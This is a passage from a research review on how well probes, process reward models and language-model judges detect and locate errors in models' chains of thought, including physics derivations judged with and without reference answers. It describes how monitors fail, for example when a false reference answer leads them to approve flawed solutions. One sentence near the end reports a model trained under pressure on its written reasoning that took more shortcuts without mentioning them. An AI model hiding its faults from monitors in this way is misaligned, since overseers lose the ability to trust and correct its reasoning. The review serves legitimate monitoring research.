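The last column shows how well the running score predicts a wrong final answer. For Llama, the score classified 78% of chains correctly, but about 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so flagging every chain would have done almost as well. The result for the DeepSeek model is much stronger, because the score classified 88% of chains correctly when about half the answers were wrong.

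Early errors were the hardest to catch at a fixed threshold. The step probes had a sensitivity of about 0.3 in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with more than 0.8 in the last third. Early errors can also affect more of the later steps. AUROC was higher in the first third (about 0.89) than in the last (about 0.82), so a lower threshold at the start of a chain might catch more of these errors.

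The running score also falls slowly after an error. In one example, Llama had to say when the person who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. It correctly named Descartes but then made false claims about his birthplace, and the running score rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The model returned to the question and gave the right dates, but after eight error-free sentences the score was still 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would have flagged a correct answer.

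### When the right answer goes out of reach

A slip doesn't always ruin a chain, because the model may correct it later. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the decisive step, after which a model rarely reached the right answer. They took two Qwen3 models' wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems, restarted each from many points along the chain, and counted how often the new continuations succeeded. If a model usually corrected its arithmetic before answering, the baker's step 2 would be a slip but not the decisive step.

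Probes were poor at finding the decisive step. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe for this task on the smaller model, and in ten runs it never beat a rule that always guessed the point a fixed fraction of the way through the chain. Averaging several probes did beat the rule in one of two training set-ups, so the activations probably contain some information about where the chain failed. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point. A probe's ability to detect a wrong chain is therefore weak evidence that it can locate the error.

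### What a calculator can settle

A calculator can check a written equation such as 72 + 19 = 81 with certainty and without access to activations. When a model writes its steps as equations, a probe's main advantage is that it can flag an error before the result appears. Ordinary prose is harder to check because a program must first identify the numbers and the operation. Sun and colleagues used another language model for this and checked 20 of its extractions by hand. An extraction mistake could make a correct step look wrong or hide an arithmetic error.

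Running code can settle some questions that are not arithmetic. One puzzle in the work by Lu and colleagues has five golfers: Ana finished below Mya, Dan above Amy, Eve below Amy, and Mya second to last. A program could try all 120 finishing orders and find the only one that fits: Dan, Amy, Eve, Mya, Ana. The model's reasoning was badly confused, but it correctly answered that Mya was second to last, as the puzzle itself states. The answer key wrongly lists Dan, so the researchers present the chain as one that ended in failure.

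Neither tool can detect whether the model calculated the right quantity. If the baker had burnt 19 of the rolls instead of having 19 left over, the step 72 + 19 = 91 would be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. A program written by the model would also add the burnt rolls, and it would run without error. A monitor can catch this mistake, like the extra year in the Moon landing example, only by comparing the working with the question.

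## Detection rates for different kinds of reasoning error

A calculator can detect a wrong sum, but detecting a wrong method or a skipped step requires a monitor that can judge the reasoning. Process reward models and chain-of-thought monitors both attempt this. If the pattern in human error detection carries over, they should catch slips more often than mistakes and have trouble with lapses, which leave little visible evidence.

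### How a process reward model scores a solution

People label much of the training data for process reward models, which score a solution step by step. PRM800K, a widely used dataset, has 800,000 human labels on steps that language models wrote while solving problems from the MATH dataset. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) describes the labels as +1 for a correct step that advances the solution, 0 for a neutral step and −1 for an incorrect one.

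Developers can multiply the step scores to compare whole solutions. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give about 0.13, so one low step score is enough to make the overall score low. To locate an error, a monitor flags the first step that scores below a threshold, which would be the third step here if the threshold were 0.5.

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues released BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of how well language models find reasoning errors. They found that models had trouble locating an error but could correct it once they knew where it was. ProcessBench followed in 2024, with 3,400 human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems, according to *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025). A monitor has to identify the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. Researchers still use ProcessBench, as *GPRM* (2026) does, but it doesn't sort errors by type. The best monitors now raise few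 false alarms on either test. One that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 wrongly flagged 2.1% of correct solutions in ProcessBench and 5.8% in BIG-Bench Mistake.

### Six kinds of error and five monitors

Wang and colleagues also sorted 600 faulty chains of thought into six categories and measured how often each of five monitors identified the first wrong step. The first is their own prompted monitor, here running on Gemini 3 Flash. The second is a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on mathematics. The third, SelfCheck (not the SelfCheckGPT method discussed earlier), has GPT-4o rewrite each step from the relevant context and compares the result with the original. The fourth asks GPT-4o to look for factual errors, and the fifth, PIGuard, is a small classifier built to spot malicious instructions.

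The table sets some of the results beside the closest type of human error.

| Category | What goes wrong | Closest human error | Prompted monitor | Other monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model misunderstands the problem | Mistake, sometimes a lapse | Over 90% | SelfCheck 10% |
| Fallacy | An inference is invalid or contradicts an earlier step | Mostly a mistake | 77% | Reward model 58%, fact-checker 3% |
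| Calculation error | The model carries out a calculation or procedure wrongly | Slip | Over 90% | Reward model 84%, SelfCheck 48%, fact-checker 31% |
| Loop | The model repeats itself without getting further | No close match | 97% | Fact-checker 98%, SelfCheck 57% |
| Drift | The model wanders off or forgets the goal | Mostly a lapse | Over 90% | PIGuard 12% or less |
| Premature conclusion | The model answers without the steps that would support the answer | Lapse | Over 90% | Fact-checker 84%, reward model 46% |

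Some categories fit the human error scheme better than others. A calculation error is a clear slip, and a premature conclusion is a fairly clear lapse. A fallacy is usually a mistake, because the model correctly applies an invalid rule, but a contradiction between two steps could also come from a slip. Misreadings are the hardest to classify. In one example, a model read "twice the amount" as half, which might be a slip of attention or a real misunderstanding.

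The reward model located 84% of calculation errors, 58% of fallacies and 46% of premature conclusions. The first two figures are close to the 87% of execution errors and 52% of method errors that people noticed in Allwood's statistics problems, although the reward model had the harder task of identifying the faulty step. With about 100 chains in each category, the 26-point gap between calculation errors and fallacies has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 12-point gap between fallacies and premature conclusions could be noise.

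The prompted monitor was also weakest on fallacies. Wang and colleagues explain that a fallacy can be internally consistent and still invalid, so a monitor has to judge the argument and cannot just look for facts or patterns that don't match. The prompted monitor's 77% detection rate was still far higher than the other monitors' rates.

SelfCheck found 48% of calculation errors but only 10% of misreadings. This fits the earlier account of repeated sampling, since a model that redoes a sum often gets a different answer, while one that has misread a problem tends to misread it again. However, SelfCheck also flagged 59% of the correct solutions in ProcessBench, a higher rate than it achieved on calculation errors.

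The fact-checker's detection rates seem odd, at 3% for fallacies but 98% for loops. False alarms may explain some of this, because it also flagged 84% of the correct solutions in ProcessBench and 91% of those in BIG-Bench Mistake. A monitor that flags almost everything will often name the right step when the error comes near the start. A chain that jumps to its answer goes wrong almost immediately, so the fact-checker's 84% detection rate for premature conclusions may be weak evidence of good judgement.

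The reward model wrongly flagged 3.6% of the correct solutions in ProcessBench, which consists of mathematics, but 41% of those in the more varied BIG-Bench Mistake. The difference is probably due to the model's training on mathematics.

### What else differs between the categories

Many of the chains come from runs that the researchers had deliberately disturbed, so the six categories differ in more than the type of error. For an earlier version of the paper, annotators labelled 1,000 chains from undisturbed work on olympiad mathematics. Of the errors in those chains, 35% were fallacies, 25% were calculation errors and most of the rest were misreadings of some kind. Loops, drift and premature conclusions together made up at most 1.7%. High scores on those three categories may therefore show that a monitor can recognise a disturbed run. The comparison between calculation errors and fallacies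 is safer because both are common in ordinary work, but it isn't free of the problem, since nearly half the errors in one of the disturbed sets were calculation errors.

It is also unclear how many chains of each type came from each source. The appendix gives no breakdown, so readers cannot separate the ordinary calculation errors from the induced ones. Wang and colleagues write that they took 100 chains per source, but the results suggest about 100 per category. Nearly all the category scores are whole percentages, and the exception, SelfCheck's 9.90% on misreadings, fits 10 out of 101. SelfCheck's overall score of 33.11% fits 199 out of 601. The overall scores also match an equal weighting of the six categories.

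If the categories were equal in size, the reward model's overall score of 74% implies that it averaged about 86% on misreadings, loops and drift, so it was weak specifically on fallacies and premature conclusions. On the same assumption, the prompted monitor's overall score of 92% implies an average of about 95% outside fallacies. In ordinary olympiad work, where 35% of errors are fallacies, the prompted monitor would catch about 89% of errors at the same rates, and fallacies would account for roughly 70% of those it missed.

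The prompted monitor also had the advantage of a prompt that described the six categories annotators had used to label the test. Without those descriptions, localisation fell from 92% to 59% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 90% to 73% with GPT-5.5, but only from 90% to 89% with Qwen3.5-35B. Some models seem to find errors much better when the prompt describes what to look for, so the scores may overstate how well they find kinds of error that nobody has listed.

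### Changing one thing in a correct solution

Researchers can avoid confusing an error's type with its source by inserting errors into correct solutions. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) did this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* to test CoT-Pass@k, a measure of reasoning ability. It counts a solution only if the final answer is right and a judge model approves the reasoning, so its value depends on whether the judge can spot bad reasoning.

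They took 720 correct solutions that two small Qwen3.5 models had written to competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four faulty copies of each:

- In the first, it changed one number in the middle of the working.
- In the second, it deleted the last quarter of the working but kept the answer.
- In the third, it changed only the final answer.
- In the fourth, it replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared.

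Each of three judge models gave three verdicts on every version, and the majority verdict counted as that judge's decision. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge did not approve.

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correct | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| One number changed in the working | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Last quarter deleted | 15% | 8% | 13% |
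| Final answer changed | 82% | 66% | 29% |
| Answer changed throughout | 75% | 46% | 38% |

When a number was changed, the judges did no better than chance. They rejected the faulty copies about as often as the originals, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, and the size of the change made little difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were much better at rejecting a wrong final answer, but less so when the working agreed with it. A judge that redid the mathematics would have no reason to approve the consistent version more often. Bertolazzi and colleagues had found the same weakness in small models. R1-distill, the judge chosen for CoT-Pass@k, instead approved most wrong answers whether or not the working agreed with them.

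These results look hard to reconcile with a monitor that locates over 90% of calculation errors. One difference is that the solution usually still reached the right answer despite the inserted number, so the error resembles a typing mistake more than a miscalculation that spreads. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used each inserted number. They point out that a lenient judge might accept such an edit, although the judges' instructions asked for a solution free of reasoning errors.

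The length of the solutions may also explain some of the missed errors. The median solution to the competition problems was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, depending on the set, and the judge gave one verdict on the whole text, whereas the monitor built by Wang and colleagues gives a verdict on each step. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges also missed the changed numbers in the Portuguese exams, where the median solution was 3,700 tokens.

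An experiment by Mittal and Arike shows how much error detection depends on the question the judge is asked. They took 450 correct solutions with a median of 13 steps and had a language model rewrite one step from the middle so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. In one version, a judge saw the solution up to the altered step and had to say whether that step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to name the first faulty step.

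| Judge | One step: errors flagged | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: flagged | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 68% | 40% |

When the judges saw the whole solution, they still flagged most faulty solutions, but they also flagged about half of the correct ones. They tended to place the error too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first suspicious step. They raised far fewer false alarms when judging one step at a time, though they also did not have to search for the error.

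In the same experiment, o4-mini judged one step at a time and caught 93% of the steps with a changed number, 95% of those with a changed operator (such as a plus turned into a minus), and 81% of those with moderate rewording. Only 37 steps had moderate rewording, so the true rate for that group could be more than ten points higher or lower. The steps that o4-mini missed also contained fewer mathematical symbols. Errors expressed in words may therefore be harder to catch than errors in a formula, which would help explain the low scores on fallacies. But the steps were grouped by how much of the text changed, which doesn't reliably show the type of reasoning error. A changed number, for example, can come from a wrong method as easily as from an arithmetic mistake.

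### Steps that are missing

A step scorer has a basic difficulty with omissions because it can score only the steps present. In the problem where the baker makes 72 rolls, has 19 left from yesterday and sells 31, a model that omits the 19 writes "6 × 12 = 72" and then "72 − 31 = 41". Both equations are correct, and the missing addition receives no score. The scorer can catch the error only by giving the subtraction a low score, which requires comparing that step with the problem and detecting that the 19 leftover rolls are missing.

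Wang and colleagues attribute the reward model's 46% on premature conclusions to the skipped step, which leaves nothing to score. Their own monitor receives the problem and all the earlier steps, and its prompt lists premature conclusions as an error. It localised over 90% of them, so omissions are not hard for every monitor.

Song and colleagues tested the same reward model on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o insert different kinds of fault into correct PRM800K solutions, using about 750 problems for most kinds. Their score combines how well a monitor identifies right and wrong steps, and random guessing scores 50.

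| Kind of fault | Closest human error | Reward model used by Wang and colleagues | Average of 14 reward models | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that contradicts known facts | Mistake | 71.8 | 61.5 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Rule used where it does not apply | Rule-based mistake | 66.3 | 56.3 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Steps that contradict each other | Slip or mistake | 67.3 | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
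| Missing condition or premise | Lapse | 57.6 | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Unnecessary step | None, since the result is unaffected | 49.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 | 80.2 |

Missing conditions were harder to detect than false statements for the reward models and Gemini. The gap was 14 points for the reward model that Wang and colleagues used. People reading someone else's solution seem to have had little extra trouble with omissions, with a gap of only 3 points on 50 problems of each kind. The reward models also performed at chance on unnecessary steps, which is less surprising, since a step can be correct without being needed.

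Many of these reward models approve too readily. One accepted 95% of the correct steps but flagged only 13% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 83% and flagged 58%. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) also found reward models that did worse than guessing because they strongly favoured one verdict, in some cases rejection. Such a model can still help choose between solutions. Song and colleagues describe one that scored 47.0 on finding faults, below chance, yet picked the right answer from eight attempts slightly more often than the Qwen model in the table.

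Other tests of omission delete text, which is not quite the same. When Taşaltı and colleagues removed the last quarter of the working, approval fell by only 3 to 8 points, and they consider this an upper limit because the cut was visible. Mittal and Arike removed some of the middle steps and asked judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. As the share removed grew from 10% to 70%, o4-mini's average rating fell from 3.75 to 2.91. The reference rating, from a copy of GPT-4.1 that was shown what was missing, fell from 3.47 to 2.17.

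In both experiments, the solver had done the deleted steps correctly, and the remaining text still relied on their results. The judges therefore missed a gap in the explanation of sound reasoning. Forgetting the 19 rolls, by contrast, changes the answer, so a monitor that can solve the problem itself could also notice the mistake by comparing answers. These experiments therefore probably overstate how hard real lapses are to catch.

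### Errors that models make on their own

Inserted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a test set of natural errors. It has 1,236 long chains of thought from three reasoning models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Graduates in the relevant subjects marked the faulty sections.

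Most monitors were best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting strategy errors, where the model had chosen a poor approach. DeepSeek V3 had an F1 score of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. F1 combines the share of errors that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. One of the reward models scored 22% on calculation errors and much lower on the other four common types.

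The subject does not seem to explain this gap. Calculation errors are especially common in mathematics, but errors in mathematics do not seem easier to catch overall. DeepSeek V3 scored between 27% and 28% in all four subjects, and GPT-4 Turbo, the best monitor, scored lowest in mathematics. The frequency of each error type could still play a part, because a rarer type tends to have a lower F1 score even when the monitor's sensitivity is the same.

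The overall scores were low. GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 0.57, and only 37% of its flags were justified. The reward model that Wang and colleagues later used had a sensitivity of 0.30. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current monitors. The order of the error types has been more stable, since the reward model and the prompted monitor in the 2026 comparison also did worse on fallacies than on calculation errors.

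## Eight monitors reading physics derivations

Researchers usually test monitors on problems with known answers, and some tests let the monitor see the answer key. A monitor with the key can flag a wrong solution by comparing its last line with the key, without following the derivation. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much of a monitor's score comes from that comparison. They used errors that models had made on their own, which avoids the doubts about inserted errors.

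### The questions and the solutions

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 questions in physics and neighbouring fields and kept the 144 that used only text and had one exact answer. They then removed those that did not need several steps of reasoning, including those that only asked for a fact, leaving 99.

The study therefore cannot compare detection of reasoning mistakes with detection of factual recall errors. The derivations probably still contain some recall errors, since a misremembered physical law counts as a false step, but the labels do not separate these from faulty inferences.

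Nine of the 99 questions went into a pilot study. The researchers dropped another 11 because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue, for example, depends on a maximum number of load cycles, and both one million and ten million are standard choices.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the remaining 79 questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had the right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite a false step. Those 24 are the key test of whether a monitor checks reasoning, because it can't detect the error from the final answer.

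### Labelling the first false step

A step counts as false if it contains a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. An abandoned approach counts as an error only if it includes a false claim, and a missing derivation counts only if it leads to one. The scores therefore provide little evidence about lapses, where a model leaves out something it needed.

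The label marks the *earliest* false step, which may not be the one that makes the final answer wrong. In the annotators' training example, the problem has a body falling from height R. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use that value consistently, but a separate error in step 7 determines the final number. The correct label is step 2, so a monitor that pointed to step 7 would fail on localisation even though it had found the more damaging error.

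Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing a label that GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

The physicists and the debating models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions they had both labelled, and on whether there was a false step for 79.3%. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. So a monitor that names the labelled step in half the faulty solutions it flags agrees with the labels about as often as the physicists and the models agreed with each other.

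Labelling the type of error worked less well. In the pilot, six annotators marked 18 solutions and classified each error. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right, 86% on whether there was an error and 43% on the exact step. But 74.5% of the judgements about error type fell into two categories, and the researchers dropped that label. Most of the errors may have been of two kinds, or the annotators may have been unable to tell the other kinds apart. The study therefore has no separate sensitivities for slips and mistakes. The result is also a reason to be cautious about studies that sort errors into fine categories without reporting how well their annotators agreed.

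### Detection without the reference answer

Eight monitors read each complete solution and reported whether it contained an error, where the first one was, and how confident they were. The results below are for monitors that did not see the reference answer.

| Monitor | Solutions flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 95% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
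| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.514 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Fable 5 | 35% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.901 |

Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637, but scores varied widely. Three monitors were close to chance, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 scored above 0.65. Kimi K3 ran with little thinking to save money, so its score may understate its ability.

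DeepSeek V4-Flash had the highest sensitivity only because it flagged nearly everything. About 46% of the solutions it flagged contained an error, compared with 45% of all solutions, so its flags carried almost no information. Raising its threshold would not have helped, since its AUROC was slightly below chance. The same model rejected just 7% of correct solutions in the experiments by Taşaltı and colleagues, so the tendency to flag seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the material.

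Some of the solutions that Gemini 3.1 Pro checked were its own. The human experiments suggest that it should miss more errors in these, because it would still hold the beliefs that led to them. Without the reference answer, its sensitivity was 0.08 lower on its own faulty solutions than on those of other models. With the reference answer, it was 0.09 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few solutions the test could only have detected a difference of about 0.2 or more.

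Finding the false step was much harder than detecting that there was one. On average, the monitors missed 38% of the faulty solutions, flagged a step before the false one in 15% and a step after it in 21%, and named the right step in the remaining 26%. Disputed labels account for some of the failures. The share of solutions where monitors named the right step rose from 26.1% to 38.2% on the 19 solutions where the physicists and the debating models all picked the step in the final label, although those errors were probably clearer than most.

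The monitors did slightly worse when they had to judge each step before seeing the next. Mean balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and exact localisation to 0.196. False alarms accumulate across steps, which makes this task harder. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag about 40% of clean ten-step solutions. The monitors also could not see the conclusion, which may have helped them spot flawed solutions when they had the full text.

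### What the correct answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the reference answer in three ways: as an unverified suggestion, as an answer known to be correct, or only after the monitor had given a verdict. The results are averages over the eight monitors.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Answer presented as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
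| Answer presented as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Correct answer revealed after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The monitors look considerably better when they have the reference answer, but a trivial rule that flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference does better still. The rule catches all 83 solutions with a wrong answer and none of the 24 with a right answer and a false step, for a sensitivity of 83 ÷ 107 = 0.776. It never flags a clean solution, so its specificity is 1. Its balanced accuracy is 0.888, higher than Fable 5's score without the answer, even though the rule doesn't use the reasoning and cannot locate an error.

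The monitors' improvement came from faulty solutions with a wrong answer, where telling them the correct answer raised mean sensitivity by 0.299, from roughly 0.65 to 0.95. Even weak monitors then did well. Qwen3 32B, which had been close to chance without the answer, caught 96% of these solutions, compared with 99% for Fable 5.

On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, sensitivity fell by 0.083, from about 0.52 to 0.44. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the data fit either a sizeable drop or a very small gain. They provide no evidence that the answer helped, even though the prompt warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

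The monitors were poor at recognising these 24 solutions in any condition. Without the reference answer, they flagged about half of them but also about a third of the clean solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, their balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. The monitors were therefore mostly able to find errors only when the final answer was wrong.

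Monitors followed the same pattern when they revised their verdicts. Of the solutions they had initially passed, they flagged 94% of those with a wrong answer after receiving the correct one, but only 18% of those with a right answer and a false step. They also withdrew more flags than monitors that only had a chance to reconsider. The share of flags withdrawn was 41 percentage points higher on clean solutions, where withdrawing was correct, and 19 points higher on right-answer solutions with a false step, where it was wrong.

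The rise in exact localisation suggests that the answer also helped monitors somewhat in finding the error. Some of the gain comes from chance, since a monitor that flags more solutions will hit the right step by luck more often, but an improvement remained after the researchers corrected for this. Monitors also flagged too late a step in 35% of faulty solutions, up from 21%. That would fit monitors working backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopping before they reached the first error, though the experiment did not test this directly.

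### Swapping the answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, such as having more obvious errors. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer they told the monitor was correct. They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its settings did not allow repeatable output.

One experiment used 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave monitors each solution's wrong answer as the correct one. If a solution to the Moon landing question ended with 22 years, for instance, the monitor would be told that 22 years was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than when monitors were given the true answer (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711), and 0.389 lower than when they were given no reference answer.

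The false confirmation even led monitors to pass solutions whose errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first false step exactly without any reference answer. The monitors passed only two of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one.

The reverse experiment used 50 clean solutions. The researchers left each solution unchanged but told the monitors that a wrong answer, produced by another model for the same question, was correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 0.580 (interval 0.451 to 0.699). In 83% of the new false alarms, the monitor placed the error at a step in the middle of the derivation instead of at the conclusion. So an explanation that names a specific step is not strong evidence that the monitor found anything wrong with that step.

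Better monitors were no less susceptible to the false confirmation. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84%. With the false confirmation, they flagged 19% and 27%, lower shares than any other monitor flagged without a reference answer.

This behaviour may be rational, since the prompt described the answer as correct and a solution that reaches a correct answer is less likely to contain an error. But it makes the score hard to interpret, because the score mixes the ability to check an argument with the ability to compare two answers. Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. When the researchers reviewed the 99 questions closely, they judged 16 of the benchmark's own reference answers to be wrong or physically defective. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept, but a test that used the original key would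 have rewarded monitors for approving some bad solutions.

Language models that mark answers show a similar dependence. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The error in the models' average mark, as a share of the marks available, was 0.127 without a reference solution, 0.083 with the correct one and 0.316 with a false one. Some of this dependence came from following instructions, because the prompt told the models to mark by comparing each answer with the solution.

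On factual questions, however, models can be too reluctant to accept a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked judge models whether an answer was correct according to a supplied reference, and sometimes replaced that reference with another name or term. The judges should then have accepted answers that matched the replacement, but many rejected them. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.6% to 64.2% on NQ-Open and from 96.0% to 36.2% on the science questions in SciQ. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less on NQ-Open, from 98.4% to 95.7%.

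Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the physics monitors, and there it had the largest drop when the false answer matched the solution (0.815). It may have relied on memory when it knew the answer and on the reference when it did not. In support of this, Lee and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when the replacement matched what the judge already believed. The plausibility of the false answer also matters. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open fell by only 3.5 points when the replacement was a believable wrong answer instead of a random one, and the false answers in the physics experiments were ones that a strong model had actually given. The contrast may therefore not come from a difference between reasoning and recall.

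### Right answers reached by false steps

The 24 solutions that contain a false step but reach the right answer are a small and uneven group. The researchers sorted them by how the error affected the solution.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Sensitivity without the answer | Sensitivity with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or repaired later | 8 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| In a side claim that the question did not need | 7 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
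| In a number or formula, without changing the result | 7 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

In 22 of the 24, the error did not weaken the argument for the answer. One model misdescribed a transmitted wave's phase when the question asked only for its amplitude. Another used a wrong factor in a formula, but the factor could only be 1 or −1 and appeared twice, so it cancelled. Someone who just wants the answer would lose little if a monitor missed these errors.

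In the two serious cases, the model reached the right answer by luck. One question asked whether the last in a group of a violin's acoustic parameters goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the last parameter was the resonance frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass. The monitors caught these two errors more often than the rest, but two solutions are too few to establish a pattern.

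The labels are also least certain for this group. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24, and the pilot annotators had disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which accounts for many of the repaired errors. The people and models who labeled the solutions also knew the correct answers, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers. Some apparent false alarms on "clean" solutions could therefore be real detections.

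Mathematics provides more examples where the argument itself is unsound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rewards for the final answer alone. Four annotators found 131 faults in the reasoning behind these answers. The comparison with human errors in this table is approximate.

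| Fault | Example | Closest human error | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | Mistake or lapse | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Mistake | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a result for every n | Mistake | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps | No close match | 21 |
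| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | Mistake | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when only the absolute value matters | Often a slip | 15 |

Most of these faults involve an unjustified method that happened to work, and few are slips. The proportions are not comparable with those in the physics study, partly because Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible assumption as false just for lacking support. Rewarding only the final answer may also have encouraged this small model to take shortcuts.

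Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. On these, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose these questions for having caused this problem in the small model.

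Miracle steps may happen when a model recalls an answer that it cannot derive. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the small model answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the problems with other faults. The gap is uncertain because there were so few miracle steps, and 64 candidates give the model many chances to be right. But many of the correct answers were large numbers or algebraic expressions, which are hard to guess. If recall does explain miracle steps, a correct answer can hide a failure of reasoning, and a monitor that only compares answers will approve it.

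Reading a model's derivation can reveal a gap, but not where the answer came from if the model never wrote that down. Mang and colleagues cut miracle steps by 71% by training the model with rewards from a monitor that scored its whole solution against a checklist for each problem. However, a model trained with such rewards may learn to keep faults out of its written reasoning while still making them. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

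## Judging factual and mathematical answers with the reasoning shown

The physics study could not separate wrong inferences from wrong facts, so it leaves open whether reading a model's reasoning helps more with one than with the other. Arguably, it should help a judge catch mathematical errors and do little for factual ones, because bad arithmetic is visible on the page, while a false date can appear in otherwise sound reasoning with nothing in the text to show that it is wrong.

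Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. Ten language models judged answers written by four of the ten (three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1). The questions came from four sets, with 500 from each. Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, and HotpotQA are factual, while GSM8K and the harder MATH500 are mathematical.

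Each judge received the question and answer, either alone or with the chain of thought behind the answer. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection, whether the judge had found an error or only had vague doubts.

### Four measures and one misleading average

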